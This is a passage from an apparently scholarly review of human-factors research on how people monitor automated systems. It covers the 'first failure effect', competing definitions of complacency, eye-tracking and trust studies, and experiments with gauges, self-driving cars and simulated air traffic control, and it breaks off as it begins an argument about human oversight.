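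Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found a similar pattern when they tested possible remedies for poor monitoring in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants performed the same three tasks over three 30-minute sessions. The automation failed repeatedly, and all groups detected few of the failures during the first 40 minutes.

The researchers then had some participants do the engine task by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, before switching the automation back on. Everyone in one group did this, regardless of their performance. In another group, only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did it. Control participants supervised the automation throughout. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more of the automation's failures.

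Both the group selected for poor performance and the group in which everyone had the manual spell improved. The first might have improved anyway, because people who score unusually badly at one time tend to score closer to average the next. That does not explain the improvement in the second group, which was not selected by score.

The results suggest that repeated failures over 40 minutes did not bring detection up to a good level, whereas 10 minutes of doing the job by hand did improve it. Participants may have got back into the habit of reading the gauges, seen how often malfunctions occurred, or welcomed the change, but the experiment did not separate these possibilities. It weakens the claim that experiencing one failure is enough to make people monitor well, at least when they can miss a failure without learning of it.

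A first-failure effect could still exist under other conditions. All of these experiments used automation that failed fairly often, and people who have relied on a machine for months might react much more strongly when it first goes wrong. Later researchers, including Bailey and Scerbo in 2007, tested automation that failed less often. But the 1993 and 1996 experiments do not provide the evidence for the effect that later papers have attributed to them.

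### How the name became attached to the 1996 study

The name seems to come from separate research on how people use automated aids that are sometimes wrong. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois, was involved in much of it. *Effect of Reliability on Cue Effectiveness and Display Signaling*, a 1999 report he wrote with James Merlo and Michelle Yeh, deals with displays that direct a person's attention to a place on the screen or in the world. An unreliable cue can send its user to the wrong place, and the main issue is whether the person keeps following the cues. This concerns reliance on the aid more than detecting a silent failure.

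The version of the idea that others have mostly cited comes from a 2002 review by Wickens and Xu. According to Sanchez, they argued that trust and reliance grow as the automation succeeds, and that the first failure can reduce both more sharply than later failures do. They called this the "first failure effect" and thought it depended largely on what people had been told about the automation beforehand. This makes sense for trust, because the first failure will shock people who expect a perfect machine, while people who have heard that it will miss a few problems can take the same failure as confirmation.

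The review's distinction between the costs of initial and later failures may have made it easier for readers to combine the two meanings, because a cost could be either worse performance or a loss of trust.

Sanchez wrote in his 2006 dissertation that only limited evidence supported the first failure effect. He cited Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment as evidence for it. As evidence against it, he cited a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu, two of whom had proposed the effect. He had just defined the effect as a drop in trust and reliance, but the main result of the 1996 experiment was a detection rate.

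He and his co-authors repeated the assessment in their 2014 article, using the same definition and again citing the 1996 experiment as evidence. They added a 2007 study by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman, which used a simulated military command task in which an automated aid recommended decisions. The aid failed by giving bad advice, and the researchers measured how quickly and accurately people made decisions. Those are measures of performance, not of trust or of how well people notice a failure that gives no alarm. The 2014 article therefore cited two studies that differed in both the kind of failure and the measures used to support a claim about trust and reliance.

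Readers probably linked the first-failure effect to the 1996 experiment because they took "single failure" to mean "first failure". The automation failed once in each session, but in half of the sessions this was the participant's second failure.

The claim about trust has better support from research designed to measure trust. Sanchez described an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) in which people operated a simulated plant and rated their trust in it after each trial. A failure that followed a period of reliable operation reduced trust significantly, while a failure that followed other failures had little effect. Trust recovered quickly once the system worked properly. It also began to rise during a long run of failures, perhaps because participants had got used to a faulty system.

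This fits the proposal that a first failure damages trust more than those that soon follow. It also suggests that being first may matter less than the period of reliable operation beforehand. A tenth failure after a long reliable period might reduce trust as much as the first did, and more than a second failure that came a minute after the first. In Sanchez's own experiments, more recent errors were associated with lower ratings of trust and reliability, so the first error does not necessarily have the most influence on how people judge an aid at the end of a session.

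More recent authors, including Wickens and colleagues, also use "first failure" simply to name an event, without implying that people would have detected a second failure more easily.

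## Whether a missed failure shows complacency

Complacency is only one possible explanation for the misses in the engine experiments, though it is the one researchers have usually given. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used the word in the title of their 1993 paper, and later authors have explained the 1996 misses the same way. But an experimenter can count only the misses, and a participant could also miss a failure because she was tired, because her other tasks left her no time, or because she checked the gauges at a sensible rate and happened to look at the wrong moments.

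### What the word has meant

The term "complacency" comes from aviation incident reports. In 1976, Charles Billings and colleagues wrote a coding manual for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US scheme that collects accounts of incidents from pilots and controllers. As Prinzel quotes it, the manual defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may make a person less vigilant, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition combines a feeling, a belief, a lapse of attention and a judgement that the belief was unjustified. Someone coding an incident report will often have good evidence only for the lapse.

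Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. He defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion" and proposed that researchers study it to develop countermeasures. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a passage from the paper in which he wrote that experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, although they are supposed to prevent accidents.

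Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, defined complacency by behaviour instead, and dropped self-satisfaction from the definition. Their definition has three features: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimum, and thereby observably affects the system's performance, for example by missing a malfunction. This makes complacency easier to measure, provided that someone can specify the optimum. But two people with the same habits can differ in whether they count as complacent. For example, if two gardeners never look at the thermometer and only one gardener's vents jam, only that gardener counts as complacent.

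Trust is an expectation that the machine will do its job, and it does not determine how often a person checks. A gardener who trusts the vent opener completely may still read the thermometer because she promised to, while one who distrusts it may never look because customers keep interrupting her. Some authors treat complacency as too much trust. A 1997 paper by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, for example, refers to "human over-trust in computers (complacency)". In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent, which they describe as similar to trust but distinct from it.

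Fatigue can make people worse at noticing signals even when they have no machine to rely on. Overloaded people have too much to do to look often enough, but in practice overload is hard to tell apart from complacency. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 participants monitor several automated displays whose reliability ranged from 70% to 95%. Participants detected fewer automation failures when their workload was high, which may be because they had no time to look or because they decided that the automated displays needed their attention least.

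Incident reports raise the same difficulty. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992. The most common error in people's awareness of the situation was a failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted them. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate, less frequent reason. But a pilot may let another task distract her because she is relying on the autopilot, so some of the incidents attributed to distraction might also have involved over-reliance.

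Questionnaires have not cleanly separated complacency from general inattention either. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item scale of "complacency potential", with statements about everyday automation such as cash machines. In 2001, Prinzel and three colleagues gave it to 40 students, who also did the three tasks of the engine experiments. According to Gawron, the high scorers were worse at monitoring the automation, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand. Scores on the scale correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts. The scale may therefore partly measure people's general attentiveness rather than how much they rely on machines.

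### From a miss to too much reliance

The argument for complacency in the engine experiments is roughly that participants missed failures visible on the gauges, though they had caught most malfunctions of the same kind under manual control. By this reasoning, they knew what to look for, so they must have relied too much on the machine that had since taken over the job.

The misses are real, but some may have been late responses, which are not clear examples of someone leaving the job to the machine.

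There is good evidence that participants could have seen the failures. In 1993, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. But people who also had to track a target and manage fuel had to look elsewhere on the screen much of the time, so the position of the gauges might have affected whether they saw a failure.

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether their earlier position at the edge had caused the misses. For half of the participants, the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions throughout. For the other half, its reliability alternated between 56.25% and 87.5%. The researchers left out a constant 56.25% condition because earlier participants had monitored equally badly at both constant levels. Detection was again poor when reliability was constant and better when it varied, so the gauges' position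 cannot be the main cause of the misses. The result does not show where people were looking, though, because someone can watch a tracking target for a long time with the gauges only a few centimetres away.

The manual baseline shows that participants could recognise a malfunction and respond to it in time. But malfunctions were also much more frequent in the manual block, so the gap between 83% and 58% cannot be attributed to reliance on the automation alone.

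Even if reliance explains the gap, participants relied on the automation *too much* only if they looked at the gauges less often because of that reliance, and less often than they should have. A detection rate doesn't directly support either claim. The abstract of the 1996 paper mentions neither trust ratings nor eye movements. In 1993, Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested that the "waxing and waning of trust" might explain part of their results, but they reported no trust ratings. They informally watched videos of participants and found no systematic difference in how those in the constant and variable conditions scanned the screen.

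This observation fits poorly with the complacency account. If both groups looked at the gauges equally often, those in the constant condition must have looked without noticing the fault, which is different from failing to check. However, informal observation could easily have missed a difference of a few seconds in how often the groups looked, and a few seconds matter a lot when a fault lasts only 10.

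### How often an ideal monitor would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that detection rates cannot establish complacency. Someone watching several things can look at only one at a time, so even an optimal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a brief signal appears. A miss is evidence of complacency only if the person was looking less often than an optimal monitor would have. An experimenter therefore has to work out the optimal rate and compare it with how often the person looked. Moray later used "scepticism" for the opposite fault, checking a machine more often than is optimal.

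In the engine task, a 30-minute session contains 180 windows of 10 seconds. Suppose that the failure exactly fills one of these windows, that each window is equally likely, and that a single look is always enough to notice it. Someone who looks at the gauges in 58% of the windows, or about 104 of them, will then catch the failure 58% of the time. She will miss it the other 42% of the time, although checking roughly every 17 seconds for half an hour doesn't seem neglectful.

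If all twelve members of the multitask group behaved this way, about seven would catch the failure in a given session and five would miss it, even though the five were no more complacent than the seven.

Whether 104 looks are too few depends on how much a look reduces the person's tracking performance and how much catching the failure is worth. Each additional window in which she looks raises her chance of catching the failure by 1 in 180. Suppose each look loses her one point of tracking performance. If catching the failure is worth 100 points, a look gains her about 0.6 points on average, less than the point she loses, so she should never look. If it is worth 500 points, a look gains her about 2.8 points on average, so she should look in every window.

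If every look loses her the same number of points, the optimum is therefore either no looks or 180, unless the value is exactly 180 points. An intermediate number such as 104 is optimal only if each additional look loses her more points than the one before. This is plausible in the engine task, because she can fit some looks into moments when the target is near the centre and drifting slowly, but would have to make others when it needs correcting.

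The 1993 instructions did not specify how much tracking accuracy a missed malfunction was worth. Participants also could not know how many failures to expect, which an optimal monitor would need at least to estimate. The 58% detection rate could therefore have come from people who looked too rarely, too often or just often enough.

A defender of the complacency account could answer that we can tell some people monitor too little without knowing exactly how much monitoring is optimal. In 1993, the variable group caught far more failures than the constant group and did no worse at the other tasks. If the constant group could have done the same, it monitored too little however the tasks are weighted, as long as catching a failure was worth something.

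This seems to be the best argument that the early experiments showed complacency, but it has weaknesses. The groups were small, so a modest drop in performance on the other tasks could have gone undetected, and extra checking may take mental effort that tracking scores do not reflect. The argument also does not apply to Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 study, which had no variable-reliability group for comparison.

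Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The engine monitor is a fair example, because its green "OK" light stayed on during a failure, the fault disappeared after 10 seconds, and participants who missed it had no later chance to find out. A designer could have improved detection by changing any of these features, even if people kept looking at the gauges the same way.

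### Eye movements and trust in a repeat of the 1993 experiment

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing optimum by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, even though an unreliable machine seems to need more checking. This is possibly because a failure lasts 10 seconds at any level of reliability, so the longest interval between looks that avoids missing one does not change.

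They applied the model to data from a repeat of the 1993 experiment. Bagheri and Jamieson had followed the original procedure as closely as the published descriptions allowed, with 24 new participants, six in each of four conditions. They added an eye-tracker, which recorded gaze direction 30 times a second, and after each half-hour session they asked participants to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own performance.

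Participants whose automation was constantly 87.5% reliable detected the fewest failures, as in 1993. They also went longer between looks at the gauges than participants in any other condition. The informal impression from the 1993 videos was therefore probably wrong, or at least did not hold in the repeat. Across all participants, those who went longer between looks tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of −0.57). The square of this correlation is about 0.32, so the time between looks accounted for roughly a third of the variation in detection. The rest must come from other things, such as luck, slow responses and looking at a shifted pointer without noticing the shift.

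Participants in the constant 56.25% reliability condition detected failures about as well as those in the variable conditions, and looked at the gauges about as often. In 1993, by contrast, they had done as badly as participants in the constant high-reliability condition, which led Parasuraman and his colleagues to conclude that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some unpublished detail of the procedure explained the discrepancy, but with six people in each condition, it could also be due to chance. Until someone resolves this, it is risky to assume, as the 1997 study did, that a constant 56.25% and a constant 87.5% have the same effect.

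The low number of failures does not seem to explain the poor detection when reliability was constant at 87.5%. When Bagheri and Jamieson compared only blocks with 87.5% reliability, which contained two failures each, participants from the variable conditions still detected significantly more failures. As in 1993, the groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management.

Bagheri and Jamieson concluded from changes in scanning over time that participants in the constant high-reliability condition were not complacent, although the data described so far suggest that they were. The interval between their looks lengthened over the first three 10-minute blocks, then shortened and approached that of the other groups. By the model's standard, these participants began with a less efficient strategy than the others and improved. If complacency builds up over long experience with a reliable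 machine, their scanning should have got worse. The detection rates had not revealed this change.

The argument is less strong against complacency that sets in quickly and then fades than against complacency that keeps growing. The intervals lengthened for half an hour, the length of a session in the 1996 experiment. The fourth block was also the first after participants filled in the questionnaire on trust and self-confidence. Being asked how far they trusted the automation may have reminded them to check it, and participants in the 1990s would not have had this reminder.

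The trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as a sign that poor monitoring might not reflect excessive trust, but they noted that the test had a power of only 0.3. It would have found a real difference of the size they had in mind about three times in ten, so the null result is weak evidence that trust did not differ. Participants with higher trust tended to detect fewer failures (−0.39) and leave longer intervals between looks (0.34), but it is unclear whether the constant reliability had produced that trust.

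The confidence ratings do not fit well with the oldest definition of complacency, which involves self-satisfaction. Participants in the constant high-reliability condition had the least confidence in their own monitoring, although the overall difference between conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They knew the automation was imperfect, they had caught few failures, and they received no feedback on misses, so they may have suspected that they were missing some. They could still be complacent under the 2010 definition, which depends on whether they look too rarely and miss failures as a result, regardless of how they feel.

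### The charge that complacency is a folk model

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a concept that seems to explain accidents without doing so. They called such concepts folk models and made three complaints about them. A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure. It cannot be falsified, because any outcome can be made to fit. It is also easy to extend to situations it was never meant to cover.

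An airliner accident at Detroit in 1987 illustrates the first complaint. The crew took off without extending the wing flaps and slats, and the system that should have warned them did not work. More than 150 people died. According to Prinzel, investigators attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, with the failed warning system as a contributing factor. Prinzel added that the crew's "complacent reliance" on the automation was partly to blame. But if the evidence for complacency is that the crew skipped the checklist, complacency cannot also explain why they skipped it. The same circular reasoning occurs in the engine experiments when someone infers complacency from a missed failure and then uses it to explain the miss.

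Independent evidence about what people were thinking would avoid the circular reasoning. After a train nearly hit track workers near Doncaster in 2015, the team told investigators that they had walked back along the open line earlier that day without trouble and had assumed they could do so again. This at least identifies the belief behind the behaviour. Aerossurance connects the case to a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to stop talking about complacency and ask instead whether a person didn't perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In the engine task, a participant who thought a failure unlikely could have had the same detection rate as one who expected a failure but cared more about tracking.

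In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel, defending the concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support each concept, and that researchers can measure each one separately from performance, through behaviour, ratings or physiological signals.

The reply is persuasive for trust, which people can rate before anything goes wrong. It is less persuasive for complacency, which was not one of the three constructs it defended and which researchers had often inferred from performance. By the reply's own standard, a study of complacency needs a measure other than missed failures, such as the intervals that Bagheri and Jamieson recorded.

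Another way to make the concept testable is to build a model that produces specific results. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) did this in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, using a simulation of simple units whose connections change with experience. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the influence of task complexity and the effect of intermittently returning control to the operator. This suggests that ordinary learning can produce the pattern without an attitude such as self-satisfaction. It is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the experiments had established these findings before the model appeared.

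By 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey had come to treat complacency mainly as a matter of attention. In their account, it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one and people shift their attention to the manual tasks. This explains why participants who had only the gauges to watch did so well in 1993. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it, which would be surprising if it were just carelessness.

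The attentional account answers much of the objection about blame, since people use automation partly to attend to something else. But some shift of attention away from a reliable machine is sensible, so an experimenter still needs an optimum to judge how much is too much. This is easier to define in the spacecraft simulation that Reichenbach and colleagues used, where a particular set of readings was enough to verify each diagnosis. They could therefore compare the readings participants opened with the readings required. In the engine task, no set of checks is enough, because a pointer that is normal now can shift a second later.

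Researchers still infer over-reliance from missed failures. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants watched for conflicts between aircraft while automation highlighted certain aircraft to help them. They were worse at detecting a failure of a more advanced aid when the highlighting failed too, and the researchers concluded that participants had over-relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. The comparison is good evidence that the highlighting guided where people looked. But to show over-reliance, the researchers would also need evidence that participants would have done better overall, including the many times the highlighting was right, if they had searched the unhighlighted aircraft more often.

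## Later tests with rarer failures and other tasks

The 1996 multitask group had twelve students, who each supervised the automation for only an hour. Researchers have since tested larger groups, more dependable automation and other tasks. In most of these studies, a sizeable share of people missed a rare failure or did nothing about it, but it is not always clear that the automation caused this.

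### More reliable automation and harder displays

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports the tests that stayed closest to the original experiments. Participants did a flight task by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. Some displays took more mental effort to monitor than others. The article describes the same two studies as Bailey's 2004 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which Mark Scerbo supervised, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

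The researchers concluded that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. The 1993 experiment had found no significant effect of reliability, but its groups were small and it did not test reliability close to that of real aircraft equipment.

Display difficulty was one of the most important influences on detection. The gauges in the earlier experiments had all been easy to read. Bailey and Scerbo found that people did worse on displays that demanded more thought, and got even worse on these as they gained experience with the system. One possible reason is that a short glance is enough to see that a pointer has shifted, but not to tell whether several readings are consistent. Someone could look at a difficult display often enough and still miss the failure because she did not look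 for long enough.

The second study is the most relevant to single failures. Bailey tested whether people could detect "a single automation failure over three experimental sessions", which could mean one failure in all or one in each session.

If each session had one failure, the study extended the 1996 design by a session, and two of its three failures were later ones. Monitoring of highly reliable systems declined as participants gained experience, so detection would have got worse after the first failure, whereas a first-failure effect should have made it better. If there was only one failure in all, the decline would suggest that a first failure is harder to catch after a longer period of reliable operation, but there would be no later failure to compare it with. One failure per session fits the reported decline a little better, because the researchers could then compare the same person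 across sessions. Either way, the study does not show that people detect first failures less often than later ones.

### Drivers who do not take over

Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999) tested a single failure on a simulated automated highway, where the system drives the car and the driver can take back control. Half of the drivers did not take over when the system failed. Competing tasks are a less likely explanation here than in the engine experiments, because a driver in such a car has little else to do. But drivers who did not take over may still have noticed that something was wrong. They may have waited for the system to deal with it, or been unsure whether intervening was their job.

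Later experiments on a Swedish test track help distinguish looking at a hazard from responding to it. The participants were 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automated driving. Each supervised a car that drove itself behind another vehicle for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag. In two of the three experiments, the automation neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had to steer or brake. Of the 76 drivers in these two experiments, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

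The five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds, so they would have passed any test of whether they were checking. But none had a hand on the wheel. On average, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.5 for those who avoided the bag. But they gave these ratings after the collision, so they may partly have been explaining what they had just done.

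The researchers also gave the sixteen drivers in the second experiment an earlier failure, to see whether people would do better the second time. After about 15 minutes, the car drifted into the next lane, and six drivers did not correct it. Five then hit the bag at the end of the drive, so there was little sign of improvement.

This is only weak evidence against a first-failure effect, since sixteen people are too few to reveal a moderate change and a drifting car differs from a bag on the road. Drivers may also have learned the wrong lesson from the drift. If they did nothing, the car returned to its lane after 8 to 18 seconds, much as the gauges in the engine task reset themselves after 10, so a passive driver could reasonably have concluded that the car corrected its own mistakes.

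### One failure in simulated air traffic control

A laboratory at the University of Western Australia has run several experiments on single failures in simulated air traffic control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of the simulation, in which participants watch about eight aircraft at a time on a map. They accept aircraft entering their sector and hand off those leaving it. They also look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come within 5 nautical miles of each other while less than 1,000 feet apart in altitude. To find one, a participant has to pick out two aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and judge where they will be later.

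Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, studied what people expect of automation, as opposed to what they have experienced. Some participants did the task by hand, while others had automation that found and resolved all but one conflict for them. The instructions led some participants to expect constant reliability from the automation and others to expect its reliability to change. The failure occurred when the expected reliability was either high or low.

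Participants detected the failure better when the instructions led them to expect low reliability. Evidently, people can monitor less well even when a system has no long record of good service. Experience also mattered, because trust rose during the period before the failure.

The result also bears on whether misses show complacency. Someone who has just heard that the automation is very unlikely to fail has good reason to check it less. If she then misses the one failure, she may have been following the best information she had.

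Automation reduced participants' workload, but they did no better at the tasks it left to them, and they reported feeling less engaged. If they had stopped watching for conflicts to concentrate on other work, that work should have improved. It may have had little room to improve, since accepting an aircraft takes only a key press and a click. Even so, the result does not fit well with the idea that people neglect automation mainly because they are busy with other tasks.

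In 2025, Vanessa Bowden and three colleagues examined what happens when people have two aids at once. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* reports an experiment with 192 participants in four conditions. The simpler aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, while the more advanced one resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once, and in one condition the failure affected both aids.

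| Aids available | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced aid only | Advanced aid | (baseline) |
| Both aids | Advanced aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both aids | Both aids | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, participants noticed the advanced aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the advanced aid alone, but participants whose highlighting also failed were worse off than if they had never had it.

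The largest effect was in the group that had only the highlighting. The second row of the table implies that at least 8% of the baseline group missed the failure, since the miss rate in the second group cannot be below zero, so at least half of the highlighting-only group missed theirs. These participants were still resolving conflicts by hand, but they had probably got used to choosing among the highlighted aircraft, and the failure left them with a conflict that was not highlighted. This counts against the simple view that people monitor better the more of the work they do themselves.

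Griffiths and colleagues used many more failures, so their study cannot show how people respond to a single one, but it does show that a person's state matters. They gave 204 students 30 conflicts over three half-hour scenarios, and the automation failed to deal with six of them. Participants resolved fewer of these six when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them, and more when their trust was higher than usual. However, the same group had earlier found that people responded more slowly when their trust rose, and Bailey and Scerbo had also linked greater trust to poorer monitoring. Because the findings are mixed, it is risky to treat a rise in trust as a sign that detection will get worse.

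### Automation that is almost perfect

Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Research Laboratory, found the lowest detection rate among these studies. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 participants monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation once missed something it should have reported and once raised a false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

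Both errors happened in one session, so neither was a single failure. Only the omission was silent. Twice as many people caught the false alarm as the omission, probably because a false alarm directs attention to where the automation has gone wrong.

The 34% is about 25 of 73 participants, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 46%. The 58% from 1996 is less precise because it came from only 24 sessions. Searching sensor feeds may be harder than reading gauges, so the lower detection rate may not be due to more dependable automation. There is also no manual baseline for the 34%, so it is unknown how many people would have spotted the same thing without automation.

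The trust ratings are perhaps more useful than the detection rates. Participants who caught the errors trusted the automation less afterwards, while those who missed them trusted it more. When someone misses a silent failure, the automation seems to have worked correctly again, so a first failure can increase their trust. This supports the suspicion that many participants in the engine experiments had no more reason for caution at the second failure than at the first.

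Eye-tracking also showed that participants who caught the errors looked at the centre feed for longer and moved their eyes to it more often. At least some of those who missed the errors therefore seem to have been looking elsewhere, unlike the drivers who stared at the garbage bag.

An earlier experiment from the same group, a 2019 study by Foroughi and colleagues, found no clear effect of reliability. Participants detected the automation's failures about equally well on displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they divided their attention roughly equally among the three. As in the later study, silent failures were harder to catch than false alarms, and participants missed about two and a half times as many of them.

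This null result may not conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's result, because the two experiments tested different things. Every participant in 2019 had all three displays in view at once. The researchers suggested that people form one opinion of the system as a whole, in which case the 70% display would make them warier of the 95% display next to it. Someone who had only ever used the 95% display might check it much less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do not adjust their checking to each display separately, but weak evidence about how they would treat a system in which every part is dependable.

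### From half an hour to two weeks

Failures are far rarer in real monitoring jobs than in any of these experiments. In 1984, the vigilance researcher Craig estimated that critical signals in such jobs may come only once every two weeks. If people detect a smaller share of signals as signals become rarer, monitoring should be worse at work than in the laboratory, and the 58% figure from 1996 would be optimistic.

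Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, or 160 sessions of the length used in 1996. No laboratory could easily test signals this rare, because showing one to each of 100 people would require paying for about 8,000 hours of watching. The argument therefore depends on extending results from frequent signals to rare ones.

Craig's figure is a rough estimate, and jobs differ a great deal. It also refers to critical signals rather than automation failures. If a critical signal came every two weeks and automation handled 99% of them, the person would be needed once in 200 weeks, or nearly four years. For very dependable automation, the figure may therefore be much too high as an estimate of how often the person is needed.

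It is much less certain how quickly detection falls as signals become rarer. As a rough illustration, suppose that the 1996 practice block with eight signals lasted 10 minutes, or 48 signals an hour. Detection was 83% in that block and 58% with two signals an hour. If detection falls in a straight line with the number of signals per hour, it will still be about 57% with one signal in 80 hours, because the drop from two signals an hour to almost none is small compared with the drop from 48 to two. If it falls by the same number of percentage points each time signals become ten times rarer, it will be about 18%. The data are consistent with either curve, and they do not isolate the effect of rarity, because participants had no automation in the practice block.

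A person who keeps glancing at the gauges at the same rate will catch the same share of 10-second faults whether they come once in half an hour or once in ten years. Rarity can make her miss a larger share only if it changes what she does, for example by making her look less often or hesitate when she sees something odd. Bowden and colleagues found that people detected a failure less well when they thought it unlikely, which makes such a change plausible.

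But checking may not keep declining for years. In 1996, fewer people in the multitask group caught the failure when it came in the last 10 minutes than in the first 10, which might suggest a steady decline. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, however, the decline in checking reversed after half an hour. At work, procedures may also require people to read certain instruments at fixed times, even if earlier readings have been uneventful.

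The signals may be easier to catch in practice, because a real engine fault does not usually vanish after 10 seconds. Someone who looks every 17 seconds would see any fault that lasted half a minute. In jobs where faults persist, poor monitoring might therefore mainly delay detection, as it did at the first failure in Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic study. A delay of half a minute may be harmless in a greenhouse but disastrous on a motorway.

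Other failures have no clear starting point. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026. Participants had inspected smartphone screens for scratches using automation whose reliability dropped without notice. The paper defines a detection threshold as the loss of reliability at which half of the participants would report a failure within a given period. A measure like this may suit many workplaces better than the share of people who catch one sudden event, because when automation gets slightly worse, there is no single event to catch.

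### Professionals, stakes and training

Most of the experiments tested students or other volunteers with no experience of the job, and the evidence is mixed on whether pilots and controllers do better. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts. The aid helped when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, the controllers detected a particular conflict less well than they did without the aid. Their skill may have reduced this effect but did not prevent it.

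Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, including Stroosma and Mulder, obtained a weaker result with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. The pilots had to notice either a gradual engine failure or ice building up on the aircraft, once while flying by hand and once with the automation flying. They noticed the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, but the difference was only marginally significant. There was no significant difference for the engine failure.

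The fault in these flights was in the aircraft rather than the automation, so they did not directly test the detection of automation failures. They do show a disadvantage of supervising automation that was absent from the engine task. Pilots who flew by hand mostly noticed the fault through the aircraft's motion or the forces on the controls. A pilot who is not holding the controls cannot feel those forces, however carefully she watches the instruments. In the engine task, by contrast, participants had to read the same gauges with or without automation.

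Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had found little support, in realistic simulations with professional operators, for the prediction that more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Christopher Wickens and several co-authors replied that the sample was too small for a null result to mean much, and that the operators had reported more trouble keeping track of the process when the automation did more. Both points are reasonable. A small study cannot rule out a moderate effect, but it would probably have revealed a very large effect on professionals.

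The effect of high stakes is harder to test, because experimenters cannot put people in real danger. Some of the drivers who hit the garbage bag said afterwards that this was a controlled test and that a collision would probably have been harmless. On a public road, they might have steered to avoid it. But failures to monitor were also common in the incident reports that Jones and Endsley analysed, which came from people with lives depending on them. Incident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often professionals catch a failure in time.

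Training by explanation has had limited success. In the third test-track experiment, 60 drivers attended a class about a week beforehand and were told explicitly that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Of these, 16 (27%) still hit the obstacle, compared with 5 of the 16 drivers (31%) who had only read a short manual. Experience may work better. An early failure of the aid seemed to make people more careful in the spacecraft simulation of Reichenbach and colleagues, and a period of manual control improved monitoring in the engine task.

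Professionals who use a system for years may have an advantage over participants in experiments, because they can learn which conditions it handles badly, such as ice on a sensor or unusually heavy traffic. In most laboratory tasks, the experimenter chooses when the automation fails, and participants usually have no sign that a failure is coming. Bowden and colleagues thought workers would form expectations about when failures were likely, and found that people detected a failure better when it came at a time they had been told was risky. A controller who knows which conditions her conflict aid handles badly may therefore monitor it well in those conditions, but that knowledge would not help her with a failure that nobody had foreseen.

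## How the studies influenced ideas about human oversight

Much of the interest in the engine experiments comes from an argument about using people as backups for machines. It has two premises and a conclusion:

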